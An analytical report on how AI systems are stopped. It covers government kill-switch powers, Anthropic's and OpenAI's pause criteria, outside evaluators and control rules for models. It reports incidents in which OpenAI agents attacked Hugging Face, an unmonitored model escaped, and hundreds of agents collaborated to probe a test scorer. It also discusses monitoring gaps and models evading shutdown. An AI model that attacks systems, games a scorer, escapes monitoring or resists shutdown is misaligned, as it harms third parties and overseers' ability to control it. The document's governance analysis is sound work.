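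In the first few minutes of an emergency, the company or an automatic control should stop the system, because no government order will be fast enough. A government power is more useful on the second day, when a company refuses to act or wants to restart too early. CalMatters describes California's proposed power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Kill Switch Act backs its orders with penalties of up to $20 million a day, more than fourteen times the daily earnings of a company that only just falls under the Act.

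But this reply holds only if the switch still works on the second day. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that advanced systems run across many computers, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If an agent has already copied itself elsewhere, a two-day delay may let the problem spread from one company to hundreds. Automatic limits on what an agent can reach therefore deserve at least as much review as the government's power to stop it.

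The possibility of abuse is harder to answer. A president could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised him, or stop one company's model and leave a rival's similar model running. Public fear might make a needless order popular. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of American adults thought AI development should be paused. They also warn that it is unclear who should use a kill switch, what it should shut off and when that would be justified.

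Supporters can reply that governments already exert this kind of pressure without a dedicated law. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which Perez found rested on voluntary agreements. A court could at least examine a formal order. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Kill Switch Act would also leave companies in control of their own servers. An official therefore could not secretly turn a model off, and a hacker would have no single government switch to attack.

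The reply is persuasive only if someone outside the government can see why officials acted. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to report an order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require publication. It also exempts confidential information that companies submit from public-records laws. Officials could keep a working bypass secret, as long as reviewers with security clearance see it, and still publish the kind of danger, the evidence they relied on and the condition for lifting the order.

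An expiry date of, say, 14 days would also help. If officials needed fresh evidence to renew an order, a needless shutdown would end automatically, and the government would have to keep checking whether the order was still needed. A company whose model was still dangerous could not wait out the order, because officials could renew it as often as the evidence justified.

Officials can also abuse the power by failing to use it. A government might protect a favoured company, or a governor might hesitate to stop a system run by a large employer in his state. The Kill Switch Act lets a company appeal against an order but gives nobody a right to request one. In July, Hugging Face knew before anyone else that it was under attack, but the bill would have given it no formal way to ask for a stop.

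## Who outside the AI companies checks their own criteria for stopping a model?

A government order to stop an AI model takes days, so in the first hours the decision belongs to the company that runs it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written and published rules on when they will hold a model back, and they can change these rules without outside permission. The outsiders who gained access to the companies during 2026 have mostly examined models and incidents rather than the rules for stopping a model.

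### The rules the companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, makes its firmest promises about "highly capable" models, which it defines by their effect on AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress runs at twice its normal pace and automated research is a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace must bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

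When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, and it waits until its own protections are at least as good.

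This criterion triggers a stop only if the competitors are far behind or known to be careful, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. On the invented vessel, that requirement would be a blocking condition. Anthropic also remains free to pause for any other reason, but that gives no one a criterion to check.

OpenAI's rule depends on whether a model's ability is High or Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new routes. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

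| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could automate AI research, together with evidence about competitors | A model that reaches the High or Critical level |
| Action | Delay development and release | Withhold release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, protect development as well |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
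| Who may change the rule | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI itself |

The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The trust has more power over individual decisions than over the criteria for stopping a model. For example, if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report that contains this argument.

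The public sees a change to a company's safety framework only once it is final. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The July version shows how a threshold can move under this procedure. In it, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it enough to keep overall progress level, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic resolved a doubtful case in favour of a later trigger, and no outsider had to agree. By contrast, an American nuclear plant has to ask its regulator before raising a setpoint in its technical specifications by even 1 bar.

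### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier rule was simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It also turned much of what it had required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

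Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It said it dropped the promise mainly because a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

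The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

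The argument about competitors has some force under the cost formula. If four similar companies carried on, one company's pause might remove only a fifth of the danger. At the costs used for the vessel, the break-even probability would then rise from 1% to nearly 5%. That supports setting a higher threshold, but not going without one.

A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors, which would not happen if they all paused together. Five companies might therefore each continue at a level of danger where all five would prefer a joint pause. This is a good reason for Anthropic to want common rules. It is also a reason to have someone else judge how close the competitors are, since Anthropic makes money by continuing.

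Publication did give outsiders some influence. According to Anthropic (2026), readers noticed unclear wording, and in April the company clarified the threshold for automated research and its freedom to pause when the policy did not require it. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These changes were useful, but readers were commenting on a decision the company had already made.

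On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay counts against the view that a company will pause only if a rule forces it to.

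The condition for ending the delay is much weaker than the condition for restarting the vessel, which required a safe pressure, a known cause and a signature. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." That condition requires only the company's own approval, which is equivalent to the signature.

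*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, but outsiders can't check when a company changes its mind.

One of the new measures does include a number, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A reviewer could test that figure by asking how long staff took to discover serious problems in earlier models and how many they would have found within 14 days.

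### What made OpenAI pause in July and August?

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the paused work. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training by trial and reward.

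| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Was there a written rule beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models on research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI cites none |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The attack and the evidence about Astra | OpenAI cites none |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, still on hold on 18 August | The same two developments | OpenAI cites none |
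| Astra jobs that did not meet new security requirements | A finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | Partly: a Critical model needs safeguards during development |

Even for Astra, OpenAI was sensibly cautious and acted earlier than its framework required. The framework covers a model that reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached it.

The July pause was sensible too, but nobody could have reviewed the reason for it beforehand. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and most date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The July emergency arose from what the agents were doing during a test, which a company can miss if it measures only ability.

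The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. A reviewer who asked for a list of unmonitored runs might have found the gap before July.

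OpenAI restarted the paused research jobs one at a time, after deciding whether each could run safely. Its account doesn't mention anyone outside the company who had to agree. The company is rewriting the framework and says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. It would help if those organisations saw the draft while OpenAI could still change it.

### A half-hour limit on doubt

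OpenAI also described a much more precise rule for stopping running models. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, the teams will pause whenever the chance of a real violation is above 1%, which is also the vessel's break-even probability. California's proposed standard of "compelling evidence" could put the burden on those who want to pause.

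The rule is weaker on speed. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. In that hour, the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack would run about 250,000 commands in total if each ran one every ten seconds. For the most serious alarms, a reviewer should ask why the system doesn't pause the activity immediately and let the teams use the half hour to decide whether to restart it.

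She should also ask who can change the rule. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks describe controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone responsible for the policies behind them. OpenAI's post names the teams that should pause an agent, but it does not specify who defines a critical security boundary, who decides if the teams disagree, or who may extend the 30 minutes to 60.

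OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so managers will always have a reason to cover less. An outsider should at least learn when the coverage shrinks.

### What METR and Redwood Research investigated

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an investigation of the July attack. Its title, which Perez cites, gives the subject as the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

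OpenAI first described a single system that strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. The investigation and OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, instead described hundreds of agents working together. The difference matters to anyone designing a stop, because ending one agent would have left the others running.

Reviewing the rule for stopping the agents is different from investigating the agents themselves. A reviewer would ask when OpenAI's staff could first have noticed the attack, who had the authority to end the test, and what evidence they would have needed. The answers would come mainly from alarm records, staff interviews and written procedures, so an investigator who has only the agents' messages and reasoning can't supply them.

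The report also appeared eight days after OpenAI described its two-week training pause. Nobody outside the company could have used the report to judge whether OpenAI was right to end the pause when it did.

Outside testing can itself cause emergencies. That summer, Anthropic temporarily halted outside evaluators' hacking tests after incidents in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that these evaluators work with models whose safeguards Anthropic has reduced, and that the tests run many thousands of times and encourage the models to persist. Evaluators therefore need a stopping rule too. Anthropic has since set safety practices for partners who run such tests on their own systems, so the company also acts as a check on outside evaluators.

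### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to this the same day, according to Perez. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

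Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

The word "practices" is broad enough to cover the criteria for stopping a model, so METR could review them. It has already come close. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. The automation of research also triggers Anthropic's promise to delay, so METR was checking how close Anthropic was to that trigger. Whether the trigger is set at the right point is a separate question.

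Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its criteria for stopping a model. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board getting it and has 30 days to comment, so the comments may arrive after the board has considered the report. Anthropic says it is working towards having the full review first, which would be a considerable improvement.

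In the policy, Anthropic also promises a third-party check about once a year. The check covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures and explicitly excludes whether the results were good, a limit it shares with a plant's internal audit.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

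Under the auditor clause, an outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, and meeting that standard may not prevent an accident. At Louisville, the relief system seems to have worked as intended, but the reactor still exploded. An auditor could likewise confirm that OpenAI's alarms reach the right teams within 30 minutes without asking whether 30 minutes is too long.

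Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards could require the companies to justify each stopping criterion, but the accord does not guarantee this.

| Arrangement | Does it reach the stopping criterion? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | It covers the evidence that a model is near the threshold, but need not cover the threshold | Compulsory under Anthropic's own policy only in narrow cases |
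| Anthropic's yearly third-party check | No, only compliance with procedure | A promise in the same policy |
| Evaluators inside the company | It could, if they choose to examine it | Under way at Anthropic; Altman has committed OpenAI to it |
| Auditor under the accord | No, only whether existing controls work | Voluntary, with no common method |

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block their release or internal use. Someone outside the company would then have to decide how much risk is too much, as the nuclear regulator does when it approves a safety limit. This is still a proposal, and the law would bind the company it comes from as well as its competitors.

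### May a model overrule the people in charge?

The criteria above set out when people may stop a model. The companies also have to decide whether a model may ever act against its human controllers in an emergency, as automatic braking does when a driver fails to brake. Both have told their models not to do this.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to object, and to refuse work it considers seriously wrong, but not to use deception or sabotage or resist shutdown. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or that Anthropic is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown and from acting as enforcers of law or morality.

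Anthropic acknowledges in its document that these rules will lead Claude to hold back even where acting against its controllers would be right. It accepts this because people cannot yet verify an AI's motives and judgement well enough to trust it to make exceptions.

The rarity of real emergencies supports that choice. Suppose one conversation in a million involves an emergency in which a model ought to overrule people, and the model falsely detects such an emergency in one conversation in 10,000. Even if it detected every real case, about 99% of its interventions would be mistakes. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

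A braking system can have a looser criterion for intervening than an AI model can, because engineers can test it against a dummy on a track and because it can only brake. A model that intervened might do almost anything its tools allowed. As long as that is true, refusing is much safer in an emergency than taking control, although refusing can also do harm if people depend on the work.

Outsiders have contributed to these documents only as advisers. Anthropic said it asked outside experts for comments while writing the constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people on how its models should behave and compared their answers with the Model Spec. The companies decided whom to ask and what to do with the replies, and neither needed anyone else's approval for the final text.

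An evaluator with employee-like access could also test the rule by putting a model through simulated emergencies in which it is allowed to refuse but not to take control, and counting how often it goes beyond refusing. She would also need to look at records of real use, in case the model recognises her simulations.
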